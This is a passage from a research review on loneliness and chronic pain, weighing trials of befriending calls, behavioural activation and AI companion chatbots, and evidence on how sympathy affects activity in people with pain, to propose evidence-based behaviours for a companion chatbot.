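Only nine of the trials that Lasgaard and colleagues pooled were for people with a physical illness. Their average effect of −0.46 was close to the overall figure, but the confidence interval ran from −0.85 to −0.06, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. Older people have taken part in far more trials. *Interventions to reduce involuntary loneliness*, by the Swedish health agency SBU, summarises a review that found a small effect (−0.27) from home-based programmes for older people. *The effectiveness of interventions to prevent loneliness and social isolation* found that six of the ten higher-quality studies in older people showed a benefit. All six involved group activities, which are the hardest for a housebound person to attend.

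Visits and phone calls can reach people at home, but the evidence that they reduce loneliness is mixed. *Friendly visiting by a volunteer for reducing loneliness or social isolation* describes a randomised trial in which people with a volunteer visitor scored 1.1 points lower on a loneliness scale than the comparison group a month after the visits ended, though both groups were still moderately lonely.

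Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, enrolled 240 clients of a meal delivery charity in Texas. The clients were homebound and averaged 69 years old, and the callers were 16 people aged 17 to 23, briefly trained in empathetic conversation, according to the American Medical Association's *Empathetic phone calls reduce loneliness, depression in older adults*. The calls reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Layperson delivered empathy oriented phone calls reduce loneliness depression and anxiety* (2021) notes that a second loneliness questionnaire showed no significant difference, and that the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

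Other calling schemes failed. *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness during COVID-19 physical distancing measures* includes a 1991 trial in which staff phoned people twice a week for five weeks, then weekly for another five. It found no significant effect on loneliness at any point up to 30 weeks. In Britain, *'Putting Life in Years' (PLINY) telephone friendship groups research study* offered people over 74 six weeks of individual calls, followed by 12 weeks of group calls. The researchers told 9,579 people about the study and enrolled 70. *Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* reports that loneliness didn't improve, but that so many volunteers dropped out that many participants never got regular calls. This result is weak evidence about befriending done properly, but it shows that such a service is hard to staff, which would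 not be a problem for a chatbot.

In the trial *'Helping Alleviate Loneliness in Hong Kong Older Adults' (HEAL-HOA)*, Kwok, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained volunteers aged 50 to 70 to phone 1,151 lonely older people. Some callers offered befriending, while others taught mindfulness or used behavioural activation, in which people plan worthwhile activities and work out what might stop them. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that loneliness fell at first with all three kinds of call. At three months, it was lower after mindfulness or behavioural activation than after befriending. Since everyone got calls, the trial can't show how much of the early improvement would have happened without them.

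*Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes the second trial, which involved housebound older adults. One group had weekly social video calls. The other had behavioural activation, in which participants set goals for connecting with people and planned ways round the obstacles, including their own discouraging beliefs. The behavioural activation group ended up less lonely and less depressed, with fewer symptoms of disability.

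These results support active help more strongly than any comparison between averages, because people were randomly assigned to the kind of help they got. For a housebound person, a pleasant weekly chat may be worth having, but planning how to reach someone seems to reduce loneliness more.

### Behaviours to try in a chatbot

These findings come from conversations between people, and trials of chatbots are needed to show whether software can produce the same effects. Non-human companions can reduce loneliness. *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness during COVID-19 physical distancing measures* includes a trial of 38 people in which weekly visits from a living or robotic dog did so, but the visits were not designed to change what people believed about their friends.

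Each behaviour below is therefore an inference, and the last column gives the assumption that a chatbot trial would need to test.

| Behaviour | Support from programmes between people | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Treat an expected rejection as a guess and help the person check it | Psychological programmes had the largest average effects | A chatbot can question a belief without seeming to doubt the person's illness or pain |
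| Plan one small contact, including what might get in the way | Behavioural activation did better than befriending calls and social video calls | People will act on a plan they made with software |
| Ask later how the contact went | Programmes with a human helper did far better than those people completed alone | A chatbot's follow-up question motivates people as a helper's does |
| Listen warmly before suggesting anything | Empathetic calls reduced loneliness in homebound adults on one of two questionnaires | Attention from a machine provides some of the same comfort |
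| Find out whether the person lacks company, closeness or transport | Different causes call for different help, though tailored programmes did no better on average | A chatbot can identify the cause from conversation |

The second behaviour has the most direct support, since both head-to-head trials tested it in older people at home. The fifth has the least, but a chatbot that skipped it might suggest a lunch club to someone who can't leave the house.

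### "She never calls because I'm a burden"

Suppose a housebound man with heart failure tells a chatbot that an old friend "never calls because I'm a burden". He knows she hasn't called, but he is guessing at the reason, and "never" may be an exaggeration. He also seems to be predicting that she wouldn't want to hear from him. That prediction does the most harm because it stops him from calling her.

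It would be kind for the chatbot to say "I'm sure you're not a burden", but he has no reason to believe it because the chatbot has never met her. "You deserve friends who make an effort, and I'm always here" would be worse, because the chatbot would be treating his guess as fact and giving him a reason not to call.

A chatbot working from the evidence on therapy might start by saying, "It hurts to wait for a call that doesn't come. When did you two last speak, and who rang whom?" The user might remember that the other person rang in March, just before her husband had an operation. Or he might realise that he stopped ringing her first, as some people in pain do, to spare her his bad news, in which case she could be wondering why he never calls.

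Next, the chatbot could help him test the prediction by asking what he expects, perhaps that she won't answer or will make an excuse. Then he sends a message he can write on a bad day and she can answer in a few words, such as "I found that photo of us in Whitby. Do you still have the hat?" He and the chatbot should agree beforehand on how to read the result. A day's silence would mean very little, a friendly answer would count against his prediction, and several unanswered messages over a month would support it.

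A few days later, the chatbot asks what happened. If she was glad to hear from him, it can remind him of his prediction and suggest a time for a short call. If she admits that his illness frightens her and she doesn't know what to say, his prediction was partly right, and the chatbot shouldn't try to persuade him otherwise. He could tell her that she needn't talk about his heart. If she never replies, the chatbot should acknowledge the loss before asking who else he misses.

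## Whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, and for how long

A chatbot might make a housebound man less lonely by helping him write to an old friend, but most people who use companion AI simply talk to it. The evidence on whether talking helps depends heavily on when researchers ask. Someone may feel less alone at the end of a conversation and just as lonely the next morning. That brief relief is worth having, though it doesn't cure the loneliness. Researchers measure relief by asking people how they feel right now, often a minute or two after the chat ends. To find lasting change, they have to ask again after days or weeks, when the person hasn't just been chatting.

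### Fifteen minutes of company

The most thorough tests of quick relief come from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They first looked at app reviews and found that about 20% of Replika's mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave Replika an average of 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 from the others. This is consistent with the app helping lonely people, but those it disappointed may have deleted it without writing a review.

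The researchers then recruited online workers and randomly assigned each person one of five ways to spend 15 minutes. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with instructions to be a talkative companion.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
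| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points both in people who talked to the chatbot and in people who talked to another person. But the other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, and they communicated only by typing, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a visiting friend. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between talking to the chatbot and talking to a person. The fall after watching YouTube was smaller and could be due to chance.

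The people who did nothing had to sit without a device, another person or a pet, and they grew lonelier. Doing better than that is a low standard for a chatbot, though the comparison may be realistic for somebody who spends the evening alone in bed.

The table leaves out 374 of the 601 people who signed up. Of these, 305 had failed a question checking that they understood the survey, and the results were similar when the researchers included them. Most of the others had been told that their chatbot was a person and didn't believe it. People tended to expect less from the chatbot than they got, so a patient who dismisses talking to one could be wrong about how it would feel.

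### A week of daily conversations

De Freitas and colleagues next ran a seven-day experiment. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to Jessie, a companion that ran on the newer GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed the week. Chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. Their loneliness fell after the conversation on all seven days.

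The relief from talking to the chatbot didn't grow over the week, however. On day two, chatbot users had a loneliness score of 32.9 after their conversation, and the control group scored 37.1. On day five the scores were 28.9 and 33.1, the same gap of 4.2 points. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, which the researchers suggest may be because the daily questions felt like someone checking in.

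The scores from before each conversation are a better test of whether relief lasts, because by then most users had gone most of a day without the chatbot. These scores averaged 36.6. The researchers' model put the control group's average a little over 5 points above the chatbot users' after-conversation average of 30.7, so the control group must have averaged about 36. Chatbot users therefore began their conversations about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The first of the seven readings came before anyone had met Jessie, which raises the average slightly, but a lasting benefit of several points would still be visible.

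In the working paper, the researchers wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they wrote of "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which describes the data better. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but including the dropouts made little difference to the results.

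### Does feeling heard explain the relief?

Replika's app-store listing promised to make users "feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". People feel heard when they sense that a conversation partner has understood and responded to what they said. That feeling may explain the relief, especially in people whose relatives doubt their pain.

De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One, called Jessie, was warm and caring. The second was a general assistant that answered questions on any topic in a formal, unemotional way. The third declined every request except simple arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar correction. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and had barely changed with the third chatbot. Average scores for feeling heard were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100,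 respectively.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something measured along the way. Jessie's users scored 45.8 points higher on feeling heard than the assistant's users did. In the model, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.133 points more relief. Multiplying the two gives the part of Jessie's advantage that feeling heard could explain:

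45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

Jessie's total advantage over the assistant was 6.6 points, so feeling heard could account for nearly all of it. How competent the chatbot seemed explained much less.

This calculation assumes that feeling heard caused the relief. But people rated both after the same conversation, so those in a good mood may have answered every question more favourably. The chatbots also differed in several ways at once. Jessie had a name and would chat about personal matters, while the assistant kept to its task and labelled each message as AI-generated. In the final experiment of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, neither distraction nor talking about oneself was enough to explain the benefit. Feeling heard is still the most likely reason that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness for a while.

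### A supportive chatbot against a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether feeling heard is enough to reduce loneliness lastingly. The study involved 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, one group exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student. Another group texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. A third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

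The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted another student became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal. The peer group's loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. However, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

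Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the research team found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the human partners', so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why Sam failed. This doesn't prove that the students felt more heard, since they may have discounted sympathy from a machine. But the finding makes it hard to argue that kind, attentive replies are all a lonely person needs.

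The team suggests that people also need to give support. Students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, which is understandable because Sam had no troubles to sympathise with. More ordinary advantages of a human partner may also explain the result. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and a third of them swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. The trial can't show which of these advantages mattered, and nobody tested whether giving support was the reason the students became less lonely.

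### Three or four weeks of use

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, paid 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games. The games gave the comparison group an absorbing daily activity without company. Participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and a questionnaire on their social lives four times. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

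People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with friends and family, but this measure didn't distinguish harm from help. Participants rated the impact on a scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4. Someone who answered 2 because Replika had harmed a friendship got the same score as someone who answered 6 because it had helped one. The people who most wanted company at the start also tended to see Replika as more humanlike, so an isolated person may feel its influence more strongly, whether it helps or harms them.

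Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 981 people. Each person used a chatbot that replied in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and had either personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations about whatever they liked. None of the nine combinations had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than going without.

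The largest trial found that regular personal conversations with AI did harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part, half of them in each group. By the end, the group asked to chat was lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. They still enjoyed their AI conversations, on average more than the control group enjoyed theirs.

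In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the researchers listed meals alone and meetings with friends among their outcomes before seeing the data. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which leaves people less inclined to go out or phone someone. The instruction to discuss one's private life every day for a month could also make anyone dwell on what is missing from it. People who use chatbots by choice can wait until they want to talk, perhaps when their friends are asleep.

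### Why the trials disagree

These trials conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | What the other group did | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Rated their loneliness once a day | Whether a conversation brings relief at the time |
| Ruo-Ning Li, two weeks | Texted a fellow student or wrote one sentence a day | Whether a chatbot does more than a daily routine, and whether a person does more than a chatbot |
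| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Played word games | Whether a chatbot does more than a distraction |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Used another version of the chatbot | Whether the voice or the topic matters |
| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | Carried on as usual | Whether adding daily AI conversations to ordinary life helps or harms |

The clearest benefit reflects when loneliness was measured. De Freitas and colleagues measured it straight after a conversation, whereas the student trial measured it on day 15. A chatbot that cheers people up for an hour or two but doesn't otherwise change their loneliness could produce both results, as well as the lack of any overall effect in the Replika trial.

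Such a chatbot wouldn't produce the French result, but the French trial's size may help explain why it was the only one to find harm. It had about 6,000 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The trial by Fang and colleagues had about 330 people for each type of conversation, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 or more. A rise in loneliness of 0.1 would therefore be clear in the French data but could easily go unnoticed in the other trials.

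The French participants also mostly had to fit AI conversations into lives that already included other people. None of the trials tested what happens when someone with very little company chooses to use a chatbot for years.

### Do chatbots deepen loneliness, or do lonely people seek them out?

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots heavily are lonelier than those who don't. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they lack other company. Chatbots may also make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Both could happen to the same person.

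Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial can't show whether heavier use caused those outcomes, because it randomised the voice and topic but not the amount of use. A woman whose husband went into hospital in the second week, for example, might well have used the chatbot more and felt lonelier by the fourth, even if the chatbot helped her.

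Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. At each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on a life decision. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose social use rose tended to feel more isolated four months later.

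The first of these findings is stronger because it also held when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection. The second did not, and it depends on a single question about emotional isolation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that people's overall sense of connection is more stable. That may be right, but a chance finding on one question could produce the same pattern. The researchers accounted for events such as a breakup or a move, but a gradual change such as worsening pain could still increase both isolation and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

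A Stanford team studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Their paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, linked intensive companionship use and frequent self-disclosure to lower well-being, particularly among people with little support from others. Confiding in friends, by contrast, usually brings people closer. The survey was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot is harmful or whether unhappy people have more troubles to confide. For example, someone whose family doesn't believe in her pain may tell a chatbot about it because nobody else will listen. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social ties chat more, see others less and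 become lonelier.

Other surveys found the opposite for isolated people. In Guangzhou, Chen and colleagues found that chatbot users fared best relative to non-users among people with few human ties. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and better well-being was strongest among very lonely people. The findings conflict partly because the Guangzhou survey compared users with non-users, while the Stanford one mainly compared heavier users with lighter ones. A lonely person could benefit from some use and still do worse than average with heavy use.

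*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at follow-up. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at follow-up was associated with lower well-being. After the researchers adjusted for use at follow-up, heavy use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. Only one of the six statements in their well-being measure concerns loneliness.

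The team tested displacement by asking people at follow-up how much time they spent with others in person. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. The part of the association that could run through lost company is the product of the two:

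−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link, because the further −0.06 that was not explained by time with others was not statistically significant. But the −0.06 is three times as large as the part they attribute to reduced contact, so by their own estimates that part accounts for about a quarter of the association.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the same follow-up survey measured both chatbot use and time with people. Someone with bad arthritis might have stopped going out before they started chatting in the evenings. Heavier users were also less likely to return for the second survey, and statistical corrections can only partly account for this.

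Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, examined the Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared changes in these users' writing with changes in the writing of similar people who used other AI tools or none. The Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased, but so did their attention to other people.

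Comparing changes removes stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, but not the effect of a crisis that leads someone to download the app. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone on a fixed income who had been losing friends and wondered whether Replika could help. That person's loneliness was growing before the app could have had any effect. People may also write more about loneliness once they join a forum where others do.

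Most users notice no lasting difference in their loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 US adults, 45% said chatbots had not changed their loneliness, 10% said chatbots had eased it, 5% said chatbots had made it worse, and 40% had never used one. These answers are weak evidence because people may judge the effect by how a conversation felt, and the French participants liked the conversations that left them lonelier.

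Lonely people tend to seek out chatbots, which probably explains much of the link between heavy use and loneliness. This tendency appeared on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, and it could produce the link even if chatbots did no harm. But it can't explain the result of the French trial, where people were randomly assigned to chat or not. Daily AI conversations can therefore make some people lonelier, at least when added to an ordinary social life. There is much less reason to think that the effect is large, or that it is greatest for isolated people.

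### When there is nobody to text

None of these studies was designed to recruit people who were ill, in pain or housebound. The participants in De Freitas and colleagues' one-week experiment averaged 40 years old and came from a website for paid online tasks. Guingrich and Graziano's volunteers had a median age of 32. The Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues first surveyed averaged 30, and 59% were in a relationship. The students in the peer-texting trial were surrounded by people their own age, and Petrova notes that most weren't severely lonely at the start.

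A woman who can't leave her flat may not have a friendly student to talk to, and on most evenings her choice could be between a chatbot and nothing. The journal is then a fairer comparison than the peer, and the student trial suggests that a chatbot would improve her mood but not make her less lonely two weeks later. The 15-minute experiment is more encouraging, because people left alone with their thoughts grew lonelier while those with a chatbot felt better. An hour of relief every evening could matter a great deal to her even if she woke up just as lonely each day.

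Dunn, the student trial's senior author, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. In UBC's account of the trial, Dunn says AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. But the Association for Psychological Science reports that it is still unknown whether they help the severely lonely, who may also be more vulnerable to becoming isolated. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have felt better anyway.

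The French findings might apply only partly to the woman in the flat. If she already eats every dinner alone, a chatbot can't make her eat alone more often. Brooding is a more serious worry, because pain gives her plenty to brood about and nobody comes in to change the subject. The students' experience raises another problem, because people who are ill often spend their days receiving help. If giving help is what makes company satisfying, a chatbot that only listens to her leaves that need unmet. It would do better to ask whether her sister has had her exam results yet, and suggest sending her a message to wish her luck.

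Some experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot can help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study by Dunn and colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and half talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the preparation helped them work out how to start. Someone who keeps cancelling lunch because of back pain could use a chatbot to find an opening sentence, and then ring her sister.

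## Comforting someone in pain without encouraging inactivity

Pain researchers have long worried that certain kinds of sympathy lead people in pain to do less, and that doing less eventually makes their pain worse. If so, a chatbot that offers comfort every day could gradually harm someone while seeming kind. The evidence supports only part of this concern, which comes from a theory of how pain becomes disabling and from research on couples.

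### How fear of pain can become disability

The fear-avoidance model tries to explain why some people recover from a painful episode and others don't. In its original form, as *Are We Any Closer to Understanding How Chronic Pain Develops?* describes it, people with little fear of pain keep moving and recover. Frightened people avoid whatever might hurt, which strengthens the fear. Later versions added more steps, which *Endurance and avoidance response patterns in pain patients* sets out. For a woman who hurts her back lifting a laundry basket, they might go like this:

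1. **Pain.** She feels a sharp pain in her lower back.
2. **Catastrophic interpretation.** She takes the pain as a sign of serious damage, can't stop thinking about it and feels helpless. Psychologists call this catastrophizing.
3. **Fear of movement.** She becomes afraid of bending and pays close attention to her back, so she notices more pain.
4. **Avoidance.** She stops lifting, then shopping, then going to choir. Each time she stays at home she hurts less and worries less, and this relief makes her more likely to stay at home again.
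5. **Disability.** Over the following months she loses strength, company and things to look forward to, and she becomes depressed.
6. **More pain.** Ordinary movements now hurt more than they used to, which seems to confirm that her back is damaged.

A chatbot could make this worse at the second step by agreeing that the pain sounds serious, and at the fourth by adding praise and company to the relief she already gets from staying at home.

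Protecting a sore back is sensible at first. *Generalization of fear of movement-related pain and avoidance behavior* explains that this becomes a problem when people keep protecting themselves after the injury has healed, or start avoiding movements that only resemble the one that first hurt. A woman with a sore back might at first avoid lifting laundry baskets and later refuse to sit on a friend's low sofa.

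Few studies have tested the whole fear-avoidance model, although *The role of dispositional mindfulness in the fear-avoidance model of pain* reports that the evidence generally supports its separate links. For example, *The Association between Symptoms, Pain Coping Strategies, and Physical Activity* cites research that followed people with osteoarthritis over time and linked coping by resting to disability. But people whose joints are getting worse also have more reason to rest. *The relationship between psychosocial factors and reported disability* describes a study of people with fibromyalgia in which fear was unrelated to disability or catastrophizing. The model describes something that can happen to people in pain, so a chatbot shouldn't assume it explains why a particular person stayed in bed.

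### What psychological treatment achieves

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) tries to interrupt the cycle at the interpretation, the fear and the avoidance. For example, the woman might bend in small stages to see whether it does the damage she expects. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) focuses less on changing her thoughts and more on building what *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* calls psychological flexibility, the ability to stay open to unpleasant experiences while acting on one's values. If singing matters to her, she might go back to choir with a sore back and sit down for half of it.

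The most careful estimates of how well these treatments work come from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Psychological therapies for the management of chronic pain (excluding headache) in adults* (2020) covered 75 trials with 9,401 people. The table also includes two newer analyses, *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain* and *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy for musculoskeletal pain* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The figures are standardised differences at the end of treatment, and negative numbers favour the treatment. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone could explain.

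| Source | Treatment and comparison | Pain | Disability | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review | CBT against usual care | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Cochrane review | CBT against an active control | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Cochrane review | ACT against usual care | −0.83 | −1.39* | −1.16* |
| Cochrane review | ACT against an active control | −0.54* | −1.51* | −0.61* |
| *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain* | ACT against usual care or a waiting list | −0.37 | −0.74 | −0.59 (depression) |
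| Liu and colleagues | CBT and related therapies against mixed comparisons | −0.41 | −0.20 | not analysed |

An active control gives the comparison group something new to do, which Williams, one of the Cochrane reviewers, says could be an exercise routine, an educational programme or a support group. Comparing CBT with an active control shows whether it does more than taking part in a study and sharing experiences with other people in pain. It does very little more. CBT lowers pain by 0.22 standard deviations compared with usual care and by 0.09 compared with an active control. If the standard deviation is 2 points on a 0 to 10 pain scale, those differences are about 0.4 and 0.2 points. The benefit over usual care largely lasted for 6 to 12 months, but the benefit over active controls did not.

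The figures for ACT look better but are much less reliable. The Cochrane estimates come from only five trials against active controls or usual care, and the reviewers rated this evidence very low quality. The newer ACT analysis pooled 21 trials, partly because it included online and self-help programmes and very small studies, three with fewer than 20 people. None of its comparison groups received an alternative treatment, so it can't show whether ACT does more than attention and a weekly routine.

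Other recent work also finds that CBT's benefit depends on what it is compared with. Leung, Low and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of cognitive behavioural therapy on pain and disability*, examined ten reviews on chronic low back pain and concluded that CBT does better than usual care or a waiting list but may not do better than other treatments. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Improving Pain, Fear Avoidance, and Self-Efficacy*, CBT's advantage over other therapies in reducing pain was 0.32, but it fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out two trials with extreme results. The advantage for disability fell from 0.44 to 0.16 but remained significant.

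People can also become more active even if their pain does not ease. *The efficacy of a clustered group-based acceptance and commitment therapy* reports a trial in which 122 patients from a pain clinic were randomly assigned to usual care or to ACT in three blocks of three days. ACT did not reduce pain or improve quality of life, but patients who received it were more willing to have pain and more engaged in activities than those who did not, and the difference was still there a year later. For a companion chatbot, whether someone got to choir may therefore be a better measure of success than their pain score that evening.

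Trained therapists delivered all the therapies in the Cochrane review face to face, so the review doesn't show that a friendly chatbot using a question or two from CBT would have the same effects.

### Believing, helping and explaining

Studies often group together different ways of comforting someone in pain. A friend who says "No wonder you're fed up, you've hardly slept" is offering validation. A solicitous response takes over a task or encourages rest, such as "Stay there, I'll do the shopping." Reassurance can also take the form of an explanation, such as "Your scan was clear, and a flare-up like this usually settles." The psychologist Tamar Pincus and colleagues similarly distinguish affective reassurance (rapport and sympathy) from cognitive reassurance (explanation and education).

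There is little experimental evidence that validation relieves pain. *Interpersonal dyadic influences on transitions between pain states* (Birkinshaw, Williams, Pincus and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that measured pain at least twice and includes one experiment on validation by partners. Validation had no significant effect on pain intensity, but the experiment was mainly about emotions and, with 20 couples, was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In a diary study of 162 couples over 32 days, patients who saw their partners as more responsive had less pain, but a similar study of 124 couples found no link between a partner's support and pain.

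Birkinshaw and colleagues suggest that validation might help indirectly. They point to growing evidence that when adults validate a child's suffering, the child may become less anxious, solve problems better and feel more confident about returning to abandoned activities. If the same is true of adults, validation could help someone go back to choir even if it didn't reduce their pain.

Explaining back pain to patients has had disappointing results in trials. *Impact of education in patients undergoing physiotherapy for lower back pain* pooled data from 8,152 patients and found that adding education to physiotherapy reduced neither pain nor disability. These patients had been in pain for more than five years on average, and most had probably heard many explanations before. Physiotherapists may also have explained things to patients in the comparison group. The result gives little reason to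 expect that a chatbot could relieve long-standing pain by explaining facts about the spine, but it doesn't show how a clear answer would affect someone frightened by a first attack.

How well an explanation works also depends on the listener's beliefs. Hunter, Gorely and Beattie (2026), in *Mobile App–Supported Self-Management for Chronic Low Back Pain*, interviewed nine people who had used a pain app called Curable for three months. Credible information about pain helped some of them feel more confident, but those with strong biomedical views of their pain struggled to connect with the app's psychological approach. Williams writes that patients offered psychological treatment commonly insist that their pain is real and not in their heads. An explanation that begins with the mind could sound to them like another accusation that they are imagining their pain.

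### Does sympathy reward illness?

In the psychologist Wilbert Fordyce's operant model of pain, wincing, resting and complaining are behaviours that other people can reward. According to *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours*, a partner who responds by offering help and taking over chores may make the behaviour more frequent and prolong the disability. For example, a husband who vacuums whenever his wife groans gives her a reason to stop vacuuming, perhaps without either of them noticing.

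A chatbot can't do housework for someone, but it can write the message that cancels a visit, approve of a day in bed and provide company all afternoon without getting tired. The operant argument applies only if this comfort depends on the pain. A chatbot that is more attentive when someone describes a bad back than when they describe their tomatoes rewards talk of pain, while equal interest in both gives them no special reason to mention the back.

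*Spousal Support for Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Pow, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence that the kind of comfort matters. The researchers phoned 29 couples twice a day for a week, about 6 and 12 hours after waking. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, and both partners rated the healthy partner's support from 1 to 4. Esteem support meant showing love and acceptance or making the patient feel valued. The study defined "solicitous" support unusually narrowly, as comforting the patient and expressing concern but not taking over tasks, which makes it closer to what a chatbot can do.

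The researchers predicted evening pain from morning pain and from how much the morning's support differed from what was usual for that couple. Using the partners' reports, the part of the prediction that came from these two kinds of support was:

change in evening pain = −0.48 × extra esteem support + 0.35 × extra solicitous support

If a husband gave one point more esteem support than usual, the model predicted that his wife's evening pain would be 0.48 points lower. One extra point of solicitous support (comfort and concern) predicted pain 0.35 points higher. If he gave an extra point of both, the effects nearly cancelled out, with predicted pain only 0.13 points lower. The patients' own reports of either kind of support did not predict their pain, so these estimates need confirming in a larger study. Birkinshaw and colleagues mistakenly list solicitous support as linked to less pain.

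Pow and colleagues also cite a study of osteoarthritis in which solicitous responses predicted more physical limitation and less activity a year later. In *The Role of Relationship Quality and Perceived Partner Responses*, people with back pain who saw their partners as more solicitous were more disabled.

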